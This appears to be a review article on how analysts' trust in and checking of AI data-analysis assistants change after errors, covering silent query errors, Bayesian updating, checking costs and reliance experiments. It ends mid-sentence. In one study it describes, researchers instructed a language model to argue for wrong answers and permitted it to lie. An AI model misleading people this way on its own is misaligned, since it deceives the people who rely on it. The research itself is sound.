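# How analysts' trust in AI data-analysis assistants changes after they see an error

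## Data-analysis assistants, their errors and how trust in them is measured

A data-analysis assistant is an AI system that turns a request in ordinary language into database queries, program code, statistics or charts, and reports the result. It lets a person get a sales figure or a trend line without writing the query, but some of its answers are wrong. An analyst who discovers an error has to decide how much to trust the next answer and how carefully to check it. She may trust the assistant too little and drop a tool that still does better than the alternative, or trust it too much and go back within weeks to accepting whatever it reports. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with other tasks, such as medical diagnosis and science questions, and have done fewer studies of analysts at work.

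### From the request to the number

A data-analysis assistant is built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, with access to a database. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a fairly typical one. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the question and three tools: one lists the tables, one looks up a table's columns with a few sample rows, and one runs read-only queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model picks tables, writes a query, and uses the rows it gets back to write an answer in prose. The analyst reads that answer and can usually see the query too, though she may not be able to follow it.

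Each of these steps can fail while the others succeed. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-written analyses, opens with an invented example. Three colleagues want to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned. Two work by hand, one in a spreadsheet and one in Python, and both get 2. The third, Alex, asks an assistant how many "items" were returned, which could mean distinct products or units. The assistant's code adds up the units, and it answers 5. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. His colleagues had seen the intermediate tables while working out their result, but he had not. Gu and colleagues describe this as a shift in the analyst's work from writing an analysis to evaluating one.

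Errors can also arise in the final write-up. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an agent whose answer-writing component receives only the first ten rows of the result, so it summarises only part of any longer result.

### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) calls a query that does not run an "obvious and cheap" failure. An impossible total, such as a region's sales exceeding the whole company's, is also easy to spot if somebody looks. A silent error, in which the query runs and returns a believable but wrong number, is more harmful.

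Software already handles visible failures well. The agent in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* validates its queries and retries them, which repaired all 160 first attempts that visibly failed. In every run, four to six questions still produced wrong results that the agent could not repair because they passed validation. Lee also inspects the result after the query has run, looking for missing filters, empty results and impossible values. Of the answers that passed those checks, 14 of 86 were wrong during development and 8 of 24 were wrong in a later round. Automatic repair therefore removes crashes before the analyst sees them, so a larger share of the errors that reach her are silent.

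Some silent errors would get past even a careful reader of the query. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative case in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. It misses the other sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now encodes the state in the site identifier.

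*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current count of how often agents make silent errors. It reports tests of several agents on 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks (collections of test problems with known answers). DS-STAR, an existing agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, made silent errors on 405 tasks (38%). The paper's own system, RADAR, which can reject a suspect operation before it runs, made them on 289 (27%). Both used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DS-STAR delivered nothing on another 84 tasks and RADAR on another 24, so RADAR failed less often overall, but a larger share of its failures were silent.

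I would be a mistake to carry the 38% over to an ordinary weekly report.

The benchmark tasks are hard, and the count covers only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out answers that were partly right. The error rate is much lower on simpler questions. Venkat and Anjali found that GPT-5.1 correctly answered 92.6% of the questions in Spider, a benchmark of database questions. At that rate, someone who asks one question a week would get a wrong answer about once a quarter. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, it was right 72.9% of the time in one run and 82.5% in another. Most of that gap came from the grading, since the first run's score rose to 82.6% when they regraded it with a more lenient grading model. Stronger models than these are available as of December 2026 and may well make fewer errors.

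### An example: revenue by region

Suppose an analyst asks her assistant for revenue by region every Monday. For five weeks the figures are right. In week six the assistant writes this:

```
SELECT o.region, SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY o.region
```

The third line joins the orders table to the shipments table by order number. A $200 order shipped in two parcels has two rows in the shipments table, so it also has two rows in the combined table, each with the full $200. The region's total then includes $400 for that order. If true revenue is $1,000,000 and orders worth $120,000 were shipped in two parcels, the report shows $1,120,000, which overstates revenue by 12%.

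Database engineers call this a fanout. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, classes it as an error of grain, meaning the query adds things up at the wrong level, and argues that such an answer is worse than a failed query because it looks authoritative. Nothing in the output looks odd, since 12% could be a good week. The error can appear even if the analyst hasn't changed her request because, as Venkat and Anjali note, a model can interpret the same question differently from one run to the next. She may learn of the mistake when finance closes its books, or not at all.

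### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust is an analyst's belief about how likely the assistant is to be right. Reliance is how the analyst acts on its answers, by accepting, changing or rejecting them, or by no longer asking for them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also distinguish trust, as a subjective perception, from reliance, as observable behaviour. Scrutiny is the checking the analyst does before accepting an answer.

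Researchers measure trust by asking people for ratings. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) have people rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analyse ratings from 0 to 100 of how likely the AI is to be right in future. These ratings are a coarse measure. In these data, which cover 240 people and 7,200 trials, 67.3% of the changes in rating were exactly zero, although the participants had just learned whether the AI was right. An unchanged rating may mean that the person's belief stayed the same, that it shifted too little to report, or that the person habitually rounds. Biswas and colleagues stress that the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

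A common measure of reliance is the switch rate, which is how often participants who have already answered a question switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Switching to a wrong answer counts as over-reliance, and rejecting a right one counts as under-reliance. This measure doesn't fit the revenue report well, because the analyst has no answer of her own to switch from. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to her situation, the share of answers that people accept unchanged.

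Scrutiny is harder to measure, since a study can record how often people check, how long they take or how well they do it. Zheng and colleagues recorded the time people spent reviewing an answer, the sources they opened and whether they correctly named the planted error. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares checking on right and wrong answers, which is more informative than a raw total. With one way of displaying the model's uncertainty, people averaged 0.34 web searches on wrong answers and 0.16 on right ones, while the baseline display produced no significant difference. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined real chatbot conversations and found that users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies where there was a claim to check. That figure misses anyone who checked elsewhere without mentioning it, and it does not show whether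 the checking worked.

The three measures move together to some degree. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But one measure can change while another doesn't, as Zheng and colleagues show most clearly. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and made two of every three of the assistant's answers violate a stated requirement. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions. Those participants spent 55 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed these differences in behavior. The experiment did not reveal the errors to participants,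 so it doesn't show how the measures change after an error is revealed.

In the revenue example, trust, scrutiny and reliance can change separately. The analyst's trust could fall from 9 to 6 when she learns of the double count, but if the report is due and she has no time to write the query herself, she sends the week-seven figure as usual. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describe a similar bind. They have little trust in AI's mathematics but use it heavily late at night, when no human expert is available. The analyst's trust could instead stay at 9, because she takes the bad join for a one-off, while her scrutiny rises and she starts comparing the total with the finance ledger every Monday. Or her manager could ban the assistant from board reports, which would reduce her reliance on it without changing how much she trusts it.

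### Four ways to respond

After the week-six error comes to light, the analyst might respond with calibrated caution, lowering her trust and raising her scrutiny by about as much as the error warrants, an amount that can be calculated using probability theory. She might overcorrect and write every query by hand from then on, even if she makes more mistakes than the assistant does. She might check closely for a few weeks and then, after a run of clean reports, return to overtrust, believing the figures more than the assistant's record justifies. Or she might change nothing and paste in the week-seven figure as she did in week five.

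### Two kinds of study

To tell these responses apart, a researcher has to observe the same person before and after an error, and preferably for some time afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from repeated-trial studies, in which a person uses the same system many times, usually in one session. Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 problems. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust. The AI was a simulation that was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another. Because experimenters control the system in this design, they know its true accuracy and can judge whether trust is too high or too low. They can also place an error early or late and compare trust ratings before and after it.

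These experiments are less realistic because participants learn the correct answer within seconds, while the analyst with the revenue report does not. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A single session also can't show how trust changes later. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure trust and reliance immediately after exposure, which makes it impossible to say whether an effect persists. It is unclear whether a participant who grows wary on trial 12 and relaxes by trial 20 resembles an analyst whose wariness fades over two months.

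Longitudinal studies measure the same people several times over days, weeks or months. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave study in which participants came to see AI as more reliable, while their views on data safety and on using AI in academic theses followed different patterns. A single trust score would have hidden these differences. Longitudinal studies seldom show why a rating changed, however. Between waves, people encounter errors that nobody records, hear about other people's errors and may get a new version of the tool, and any of these could lower their next score.

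## What a proportionate response to an error would be

How far the analyst's trust should fall after the week-six error depends on what she already knew about the assistant. One wrong report is a much larger share of her evidence after a month of use than after a year of good reports. Calibrated caution means using both the error and her earlier experience to update her estimate of the assistant's reliability, then checking its work as much as that estimate warrants.

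### The updating rule

Suppose that every report is either right or wrong and that the chance of a right one never changes. The analyst doesn't know that chance and has to estimate it from experience. The usual method is the Beta–Bernoulli rule, which converts whatever she believed beforehand into an equivalent number of reports and then counts:

```
new estimate = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)
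```

The prior is her estimate before the new evidence. S is the weight of her earlier experience, in reports.

Suppose that before week one, having heard good things from colleagues, she put the chance of a correct figure at 0.80, and held that estimate as firmly as if it came from five reports of her own. Five correct figures then raise it to (5 × 0.80 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 0.90, and the new estimate carries the weight of ten reports. The double count in week six lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82. If she had reached 0.90 over a much longer period, so that S was 50, the same error would lower it only to 45/51, or 0.88.

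| Weight of earlier experience (S) | Before the error | After one error | After nine right reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The last column is the same in every row. After one wrong report, it takes nine correct ones to bring an estimate of 0.90 back to where it was, however much experience the estimate is based on. In general, the number needed is prior / (1 − prior), so at 0.99 it takes 99. For a weekly report, nine successes take about two months. Only reports confirmed to be correct count, because an unchecked report may contain an unnoticed error.

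The rule also makes trust quicker to lose than to gain. With S at 10, an error lowers the analyst's trust by eight percentage points, while a correct report in its place would have raised it by less than one. When trust starts high, applying the rule correctly produces a steep fall and a slow climb, so that pattern alone isn't evidence of overcorrection. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models people's trust in robots with separate weights for failures and successes, which allows for a further asymmetry. If the analyst gave the week-six error three times the weight of a success, her estimate would drop to 0.69 and she would need 27 correct reports to get back to 0.90. That would be overcorrection, unless she had some reason to think the error was unusually revealing.

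A proportionate change can still leave an analyst's trust at the wrong level. If she starts at 0.99 with S at 100, her trust should drop to 0.98 after one error. If the assistant is right only three times in four, she still trusts it far too much, even though she followed the rule. More errors will lower her trust, but slowly.

### From trust to checking

Checking an output is worthwhile when the estimated chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, outweighs the time and effort of checking.

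In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much time to spend checking for an error. In his worked example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it takes up ten hours of somebody's time later. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.85%, which is 5 divided by (600 − 10). Above that threshold, the best checking time is five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error chance to 0.85%.

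With those costs, the analyst should spend about 12 minutes checking a report if she estimates a 10% chance of an error, and about 15 if she estimates 18%. So the week-six error justifies roughly three extra minutes a week. If she was pasting in the figures unchecked, she needs to make a much bigger change, but most of it was already justified before the error.

Lijo's formula assumes that checking for longer steadily improves the odds of finding the mistake, which may be wrong for a silent error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which deeper checks take more effort. Early checks catch the errors that are easy to see, while deeper ones involve recomputing the answer independently, comparing it with an outside source or asking an expert. An analyst who studied a revenue table for fifteen minutes would probably not notice a 12% overstatement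 that looked like a good week, but might find it in two minutes by comparing the total with the finance ledger.

Getting back to 0.90 doesn't mean she can stop checking, either. Lijo calculates that she would have to check 352 reports in a row, and find them all correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. At one report a week, that would take almost seven years. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the stakes, and would be far lower if an error only meant a wrong number on an internal slide.

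Underestimating the error rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a person who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time someone spends dealing with missed errors. A person who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses seven minutes to needless checks. An analyst who is unsure how far to adjust should therefore lean towards more checking. The calculation covers only people who keep using the assistant and leaves out the hours spent writing queries by hand, so it is not an argument for dropping the assistant. It is also a model, and Lijo has tested it only on an AI reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none.

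### A slip or a misread column

The updating rule treats each report as independent. That is reasonable for the week-six error if the assistant writes a new query every Monday and usually gets the join right. But if it had misread a column every week, assuming that order amounts exclude refunds when they include them, the five earlier figures would be wrong too. Six failures would lower the starting estimate of 0.80, which has a weight of five, to 4/11, or 0.36. Even that is too high for week seven, because an assistant that has misread the column six times in a row is likely to do it again.

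If the analyst writes the correct definition into the assistant's instructions, recalculates the old reports and finds nothing else wrong with them, she can count the six failures as one, because they shared a single cause that she has now fixed. Her estimate then returns to about 0.82.

So the same error can justify an estimate of 0.82 or 0.36, depending on its cause, which she doesn't yet know. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, her estimate should be halfway between, at 0.59. A sharp drop in trust can therefore be proportionate for a day or two, until she has looked into the cause. She can do that in minutes by checking the five earlier queries for the same mistake, and she will learn more about the assistant than she would from two months of clean reports. She will also find out whether she has to send corrections to everyone who received the old figures.

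### Joins and charts

An error in a join is evidence about how well the assistant will do the next join, but much weaker evidence about whether it can label a chart. The simplest way for an analyst to account for this is to keep a separate count for each type of task. Her estimate of the assistant's reliability on joins falls from 0.90 to 0.82, while her estimate for charts stays the same, or falls slightly because the same model does both tasks and carelessness in one may be a sign of carelessness in the other.

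People keep their counts less separate than that. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the experiment that produced the 7,200 trials mentioned earlier. American adults worked through ten questions in each of three tasks, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and gave their rating.

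A rating ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a rating about three points higher at the start of the next (four in a simpler analysis). Biswas and colleagues consider any carryover irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants were not told how the accuracies had been set, and it is reasonable to expect a system that failed at grammar to be somewhat weaker elsewhere. The right amount of carryover depends on how strongly the assistant's skills are correlated, which nobody has estimated for joins and charts.

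Some evidence suggests that people can distinguish the inputs a system handles badly from the rest when the pattern is clear. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), a system's stated confidence was misleading for one type of input, and people came to trust it less on that type. But people may also misjudge which tasks a system can handle. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answer on one question to its chances on others. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because its abilities don't match their expectations. An analyst who sees the assistant write an elaborate query correctly may wrongly infer that it can manage a simple count.

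### A new model version

If the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, the old track record still counts, but less, and the natural adjustment is to keep the estimate and reduce S. If the analyst's estimate was 0.90 with S at 50 and she decides that the old reports should count a fifth as much, she reduces S to 10. An error in the new version's first report then lowers her estimate to 0.82 instead of 0.88.

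When the assistant changes gradually or without notice, an analyst can continually reduce the weight she gives to older results. One of the formulas that Biswas and colleagues fitted to their data multiplies the weight of every past result by a fixed factor whenever a new one comes in. With a factor of 0.9, a result from ten reports ago counts about a third as much as the latest, and all the observed results together never count for more than ten new ones.

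An update also weakens the evidence against the assistant, because the old model made the faulty join in week six and the new one may not repeat it. The analyst should be less sure of her estimate in both directions, so each check in the first weeks after an update moves it further than a check would have before.

After an update, an analyst may also need to check different things. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out that users learn over many interactions which inputs a system handles well, and that an update may make this knowledge outdated. An assistant that now gets joins right but mishandles date ranges could be more accurate overall, yet an analyst used to inspecting joins could miss its new errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, reports that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse,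 and that simply telling them the model has changed can help repair trust after failures.

### How people's ratings compare with the rule

Biswas and colleagues worked out S for each participant by asking, before each task, what the person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 and expects to drop to 82 after an error is giving her earlier experience as much weight as ten answers. The researchers then compared each actual change in rating with the change the rule gave for that person.

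The ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The slope would be 1 for someone following the rule exactly. It was 0.52 among people who gave coherent answers to the two hypothetical questions, and 0.49 when the researchers also included people with unusable answers and assigned most of them an S of 10. Since S came mostly from the participants themselves, the result could mean either that people learn too slowly from what they see or that they overestimate beforehand how much a single answer will sway them.

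Biswas and colleagues showed in their August 2026 reanalysis that this average combines two very different kinds of response. Of the changes in rating, 67.3% were exactly zero. The slope was 0.494 (95% interval 0.405 to 0.586) over all the ratings they could compare with the rule, and 0.949 (0.831 to 1.081) among the ratings that moved. If the rule calls for an eight-point drop, an average drop of four could mean that everybody drops four points, or that half of the people drop eight and the others don't change their rating. These data look more like the second case.

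The 0.949 figure covers only the ratings that changed, and selecting cases by their outcome tends to make the response look stronger. It therefore doesn't show that people update almost perfectly once they update at all. Biswas and colleagues present it as a description of the data and make no claim about how people learn.

Some of the unchanged ratings may also hide small changes in belief. Under the updating rule, someone at 90 with S at 50 should raise her estimate by only 0.2 points after a right answer, which she can't express in whole numbers, and lower it by 1.8 after a wrong one, which is lost to rounding if she thinks in fives or tens. Biswas and colleagues fitted one model in which people round their estimate before reporting it. It predicted that 67.2% of ratings would stay the same, and the actual share in the data they used for this comparison was 66.7%. The updating rule without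 rounding predicted 4.9%. Rounding could therefore account for most of the unchanged ratings, but the match doesn't settle the question, because the model can also produce an unchanged rating by giving new evidence almost no weight.

The people who never changed their rating in 30 trials ended up worse informed, at least as measured by their final ratings. These were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. Both groups had started about 30 points off, and the AI's results had surprised both equally.

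Another experiment removes one possible explanation for the unchanged ratings, that leaving a slider alone is less work than moving it. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships on a display with the help of an automated adviser. After each of 120 to 160 classifications, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The slider went back to 50 before every estimate, so students had to enter their last answer again if they wanted to repeat it. Even so, a model with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of the students whose pattern was clear, depending on the group. Some of these students may not have been trying.

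The Beta–Bernoulli rule best described no more than 9% of the clearly classified students in any group, and in the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues it came first for only 0.9% of the sequences of ratings. The students' estimates depended too strongly on the adviser's latest answer to fit the rule. Strickland and colleagues got the best overall fit from a model in which a person keeps two running estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. The person normally reports the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough.

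With the average settings from one group of students, a single error takes someone at 0.90 down to 0.87. A second error straight afterwards pushes the two estimates so far apart that she switches, and her answer drops to 0.38. Under the updating rule with S at 10, two errors would have left her at 0.75. (The settings are averages, so no actual student need have behaved in quite this way.)

The students' sensitivity to recent results isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. In seven of the eight groups, the adviser's reliability changed partway through without warning, and a person who weighs all her experience equally is slow to notice such a change. Strickland and colleagues give the example of an attack on an automated system, where an operator with years of good experience would keep trusting the system long after it had stopped working properly. Giving more weight to recent results resembles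 adjusting for a new model version, except that no one has announced one. It would be an overreaction if the analyst's assistant had not changed, but she often can't know whether it has.

### What the analyst expected

The size of a proportionate response also depends on what the person expected. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick out deepfakes with advice from an AI. A computational model fitted to their decisions showed that people's willingness to agree with the AI shifted over the session along with their trust, and that the shifts depended on how capable they expected it to be. In line with this, the ratings collected by Biswas and colleagues were more likely to change when the AI's result was further from what the person had expected. The tasks in all of these experiments were far from data analysis,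 so they support a general point about learning from an AI's mistakes better than any particular figure for analysts.

Even when analysts follow the rule exactly, their initial expectations affect how much their checking changes, more than how much their trust changes. Suppose two analysts both have S at 10, but one expects the assistant to be right 99% of the time and the other 80%. After the week-six error, their estimates should fall by similar amounts, to 90% and 73%. But the first analyst's estimated chance of an error has risen tenfold, so with Lijo's costs her checking time should rise from under a minute to about 12 minutes per report. The second was already spending about 16 minutes on each report and needs to add less than two.

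## When trust does not change because the error is never confirmed

All of these calculations assume that the analyst finds out about the double count. If nobody compares her report with the finance ledger, she counts week six as another good report. Under the updating rule with S at 10, her estimate then rises from 0.90 to 0.91, when it would have dropped to 0.82 if she had known about the error. She appears to have ignored an error, but she has responded correctly to the information she has.

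### The arithmetic of unnoticed errors

Suppose an assistant gives an analyst 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. She checks 20 at random. Two of the 20 are wrong, which is the average for a sample of that size. She catches one and accepts the other as correct.

If she counts every answer as right unless she has caught a mistake in it, including the 80 she never checked, she will put the assistant's reliability at 99%. If she counts only the 20 answers she checked, she gets 19 out of 20, or 95%. That is still higher than the true figure of 90%, because she passed one wrong answer as right.

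Checking more answers equally well wouldn't bring her estimate to 90%. If she checked all 100 and again caught half of the errors, she would find five and still estimate 95%. She also needs to know what share of errors her checks catch. A colleague could plant known mistakes in some old reports and count how many she spots. If she spots half, she can double the number of errors she finds in real reports to estimate the total.

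She was also a little lucky to catch any errors. If she has an even chance of catching each wrong answer she checks, there is about a one in three chance that she catches none in her 20 checks, and then both ways of counting give 100%.

Catching half may even be generous for people who can't read code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals AI-written analyses of marketing data, with explanations in ordinary language. They told these professionals repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, and asked them to find some. The professionals still frequently missed flaws serious enough to affect a decision, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise. (How easily people notice an error also depends on the error.)

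An estimate that is too high tends to stay too high, because it leads the analyst to check less. With the costs in Lijo's example, an analyst who believes the 99% figure will spend less than a minute checking each report, when she should spend about twelve minutes given the true figure of 90%. She will catch fewer errors and have even less reason to doubt the 99% figure.

### An adviser that is always wrong

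Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared what happens to reliance when people find out about an AI's errors and when they don't. Their participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, half of them about physics, and said how sure they were. One question asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It goes down. Only 19% of the people in a trial run got this right.)

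Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and said it could lie. In the first four conversations, the helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, the mixed adviser did so half of the time, and the unhelpful adviser never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people ended up choosing its answer.

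The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation. This is outcome feedback, which reliably tells people after a decision whether the AI was right. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who got no feedback. In both experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, and the adviser was right for about half of the students.

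Because those two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the students harder to persuade by ending with the question each had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. About half of the students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. The table shows how many students chose the adviser's answer to the last question.

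| Experiment | Adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: conversation, student unsure | All right | 95% | 90% |
| | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, student sure | All right | 67% | 38% |
| | All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, student sure | All right | 25% | 19% |
| | All wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to whether people followed its advice. In Experiment 2, students followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had been right all four times. In the conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser that had always been wrong was followed somewhat more often (48% against 38%), but with groups this small, the gap could easily be chance.

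Students who got feedback responded to the adviser's record, but less than they should have. After four confirmed errors in a row, 61% of the students in Experiment 1 still took the adviser's answer to the fifth question. Since each question had only two options, anyone who went by the record should have picked the other one. Students followed the mixed adviser, whose record is the most like a real assistant's, at a rate between those for the other two advisers, but the groups of around 40 students were too small to reliably distinguish that rate from either of the others.

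Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. That fits Experiment 2, where students relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning and their reliance showed no trend over the first four conversations. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because confirmation seems to have built reliance too. In that experiment, 67% of students followed the always-right adviser when they had seen its successes confirmed, compared with 38% when they hadn't.

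Students who saw only hints also learned from the adviser's record when they had feedback, but not when they lacked it, so the result doesn't depend on a fluent model talking people out of their doubts. Conversations were much more persuasive overall, but on the main measure there was no clear sign that they changed how much students learned from the record.

### Rejecting an answer without doubting the adviser

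Students without feedback still rejected some of the adviser's answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was the helpful one and 53% if it was the unhelpful one. Although they rejected nearly half of the unhelpful adviser's attempts to change their minds, they followed it on the fifth question as readily as if they had never disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

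An analyst can easily work around a suspicious result without checking it. If a regional total looks odd, she might leave that region out and send the rest of the report. She then never finds out whether the total was wrong, so she learns nothing about how reliable the assistant is.

The students' ratings of the adviser changed somewhat more than their reliance on it. After the last conversation in Experiment 2, they rated from 1 to 7 how often it had said something wrong. The helpful adviser got 3.0 and the mixed and unhelpful advisers each got 4.0, so the students had some sense that these two were less accurate but couldn't tell the one that was wrong half the time from the one that was always wrong. In Experiment 1, where students got feedback, the ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, in the same order. Students without feedback also said they would be a little less likely to follow the mixed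 and unhelpful advisers in real life, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

These ratings are hard to interpret. The students may have suspected the adviser all along without acting on their suspicion, or they may have concluded that it was often wrong only when asked, because they remembered rejecting some of its answers. In Experiment 3, students without feedback gave similar estimates of how often the adviser erred, regardless of how accurate it had actually been, but those who had talked to the unhelpful adviser rated it as more deceptive.

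### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared the AI, now GPT-5, with human advisers. They recruited adults online, of whom 263 made the decisions and others acted as advisers. Either all or half of the adviser's first four answers were correct, and every decision-maker got feedback.

A good record made participants much more likely to follow the AI's advice, but had far less effect for human advisers. On the last question, 90% followed the AI if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference. One plausible reason is that the human advisers often argued badly for correct answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a correct answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, and people may not trust an adviser much more after a correct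 answer that was poorly explained. Because all participants had feedback, the experiment didn't test whether people are quicker to suspect unconfirmed errors in a colleague's work than in an AI's.

### Feedback on a model that is usually right

Feedback can also show people that an AI deserves more trust than they are giving it. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. Participants estimated every couple's chances alone, then did so again with predictions from a model that was about 79% accurate and, on average, better than they were. Some participants learned what each couple had decided, some saw a chart of the factors behind the model's predictions, some got both, and the rest got neither.

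Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 60% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Feedback raised these scores by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller, unreliable effects. This is some reason to doubt that an assistant's explanation of its query can replace finding out whether the figure was right.

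Feedback also made people react to individual failures. When participants who were getting feedback followed the model on one couple and ended up further from the truth, they relied on it less for the next couple. Participants without feedback received equally bad advice but relied on the model as much as before. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the difference between the groups is fairly clear.

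The resulting reliance was not especially well judged. With feedback, people went past the model's prediction in 21% of cases, up from 8%, and moved away from it in 7%, up from 3%. Their accuracy improved only modestly, and in one of the two experiments the improvement could have been chance. This may be partly because one couple's decision is weak evidence about a probability. If the model gives a couple a 70% chance of meeting again and they don't, it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. An analyst who hears about a double-counted order has much clearer evidence, because double-counting is always an error.

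### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who get no feedback still form a view of how good an AI is, partly by noticing how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed this with another speed-dating task. In their first experiment, 301 people made predictions about 20 couples, chosen because most people feel confident about them. Three models were each correct on 14 of the 20 couples, but they agreed with the majority's opinion on 8, 14 and all 20 couples respectively. Nobody learned any outcomes. Everyone then made predictions about ten harder couples, for which all the models gave identical predictions.

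People who worked with the model that always agreed with the majority switched to its answers more often than people who worked with the model that agreed with the majority least often. This was true whether the model was right or wrong. They also judged their model more accurate and competent, although all three models had performed equally well.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 couples how accurate the model had been overall (either 50% or 80%), but not which predictions had been wrong. Participants then relied on the model more when its accuracy was higher, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a clear effect.

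A third experiment had 402 participants and again gave no feedback. Disagreeing with the model on couples they felt sure about made people rely on it less, but only if they also felt sure about the couples they had agreed on. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to keep the groups comparable.

Going by agreement is often sensible. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the reasoning for questions with two possible answers. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

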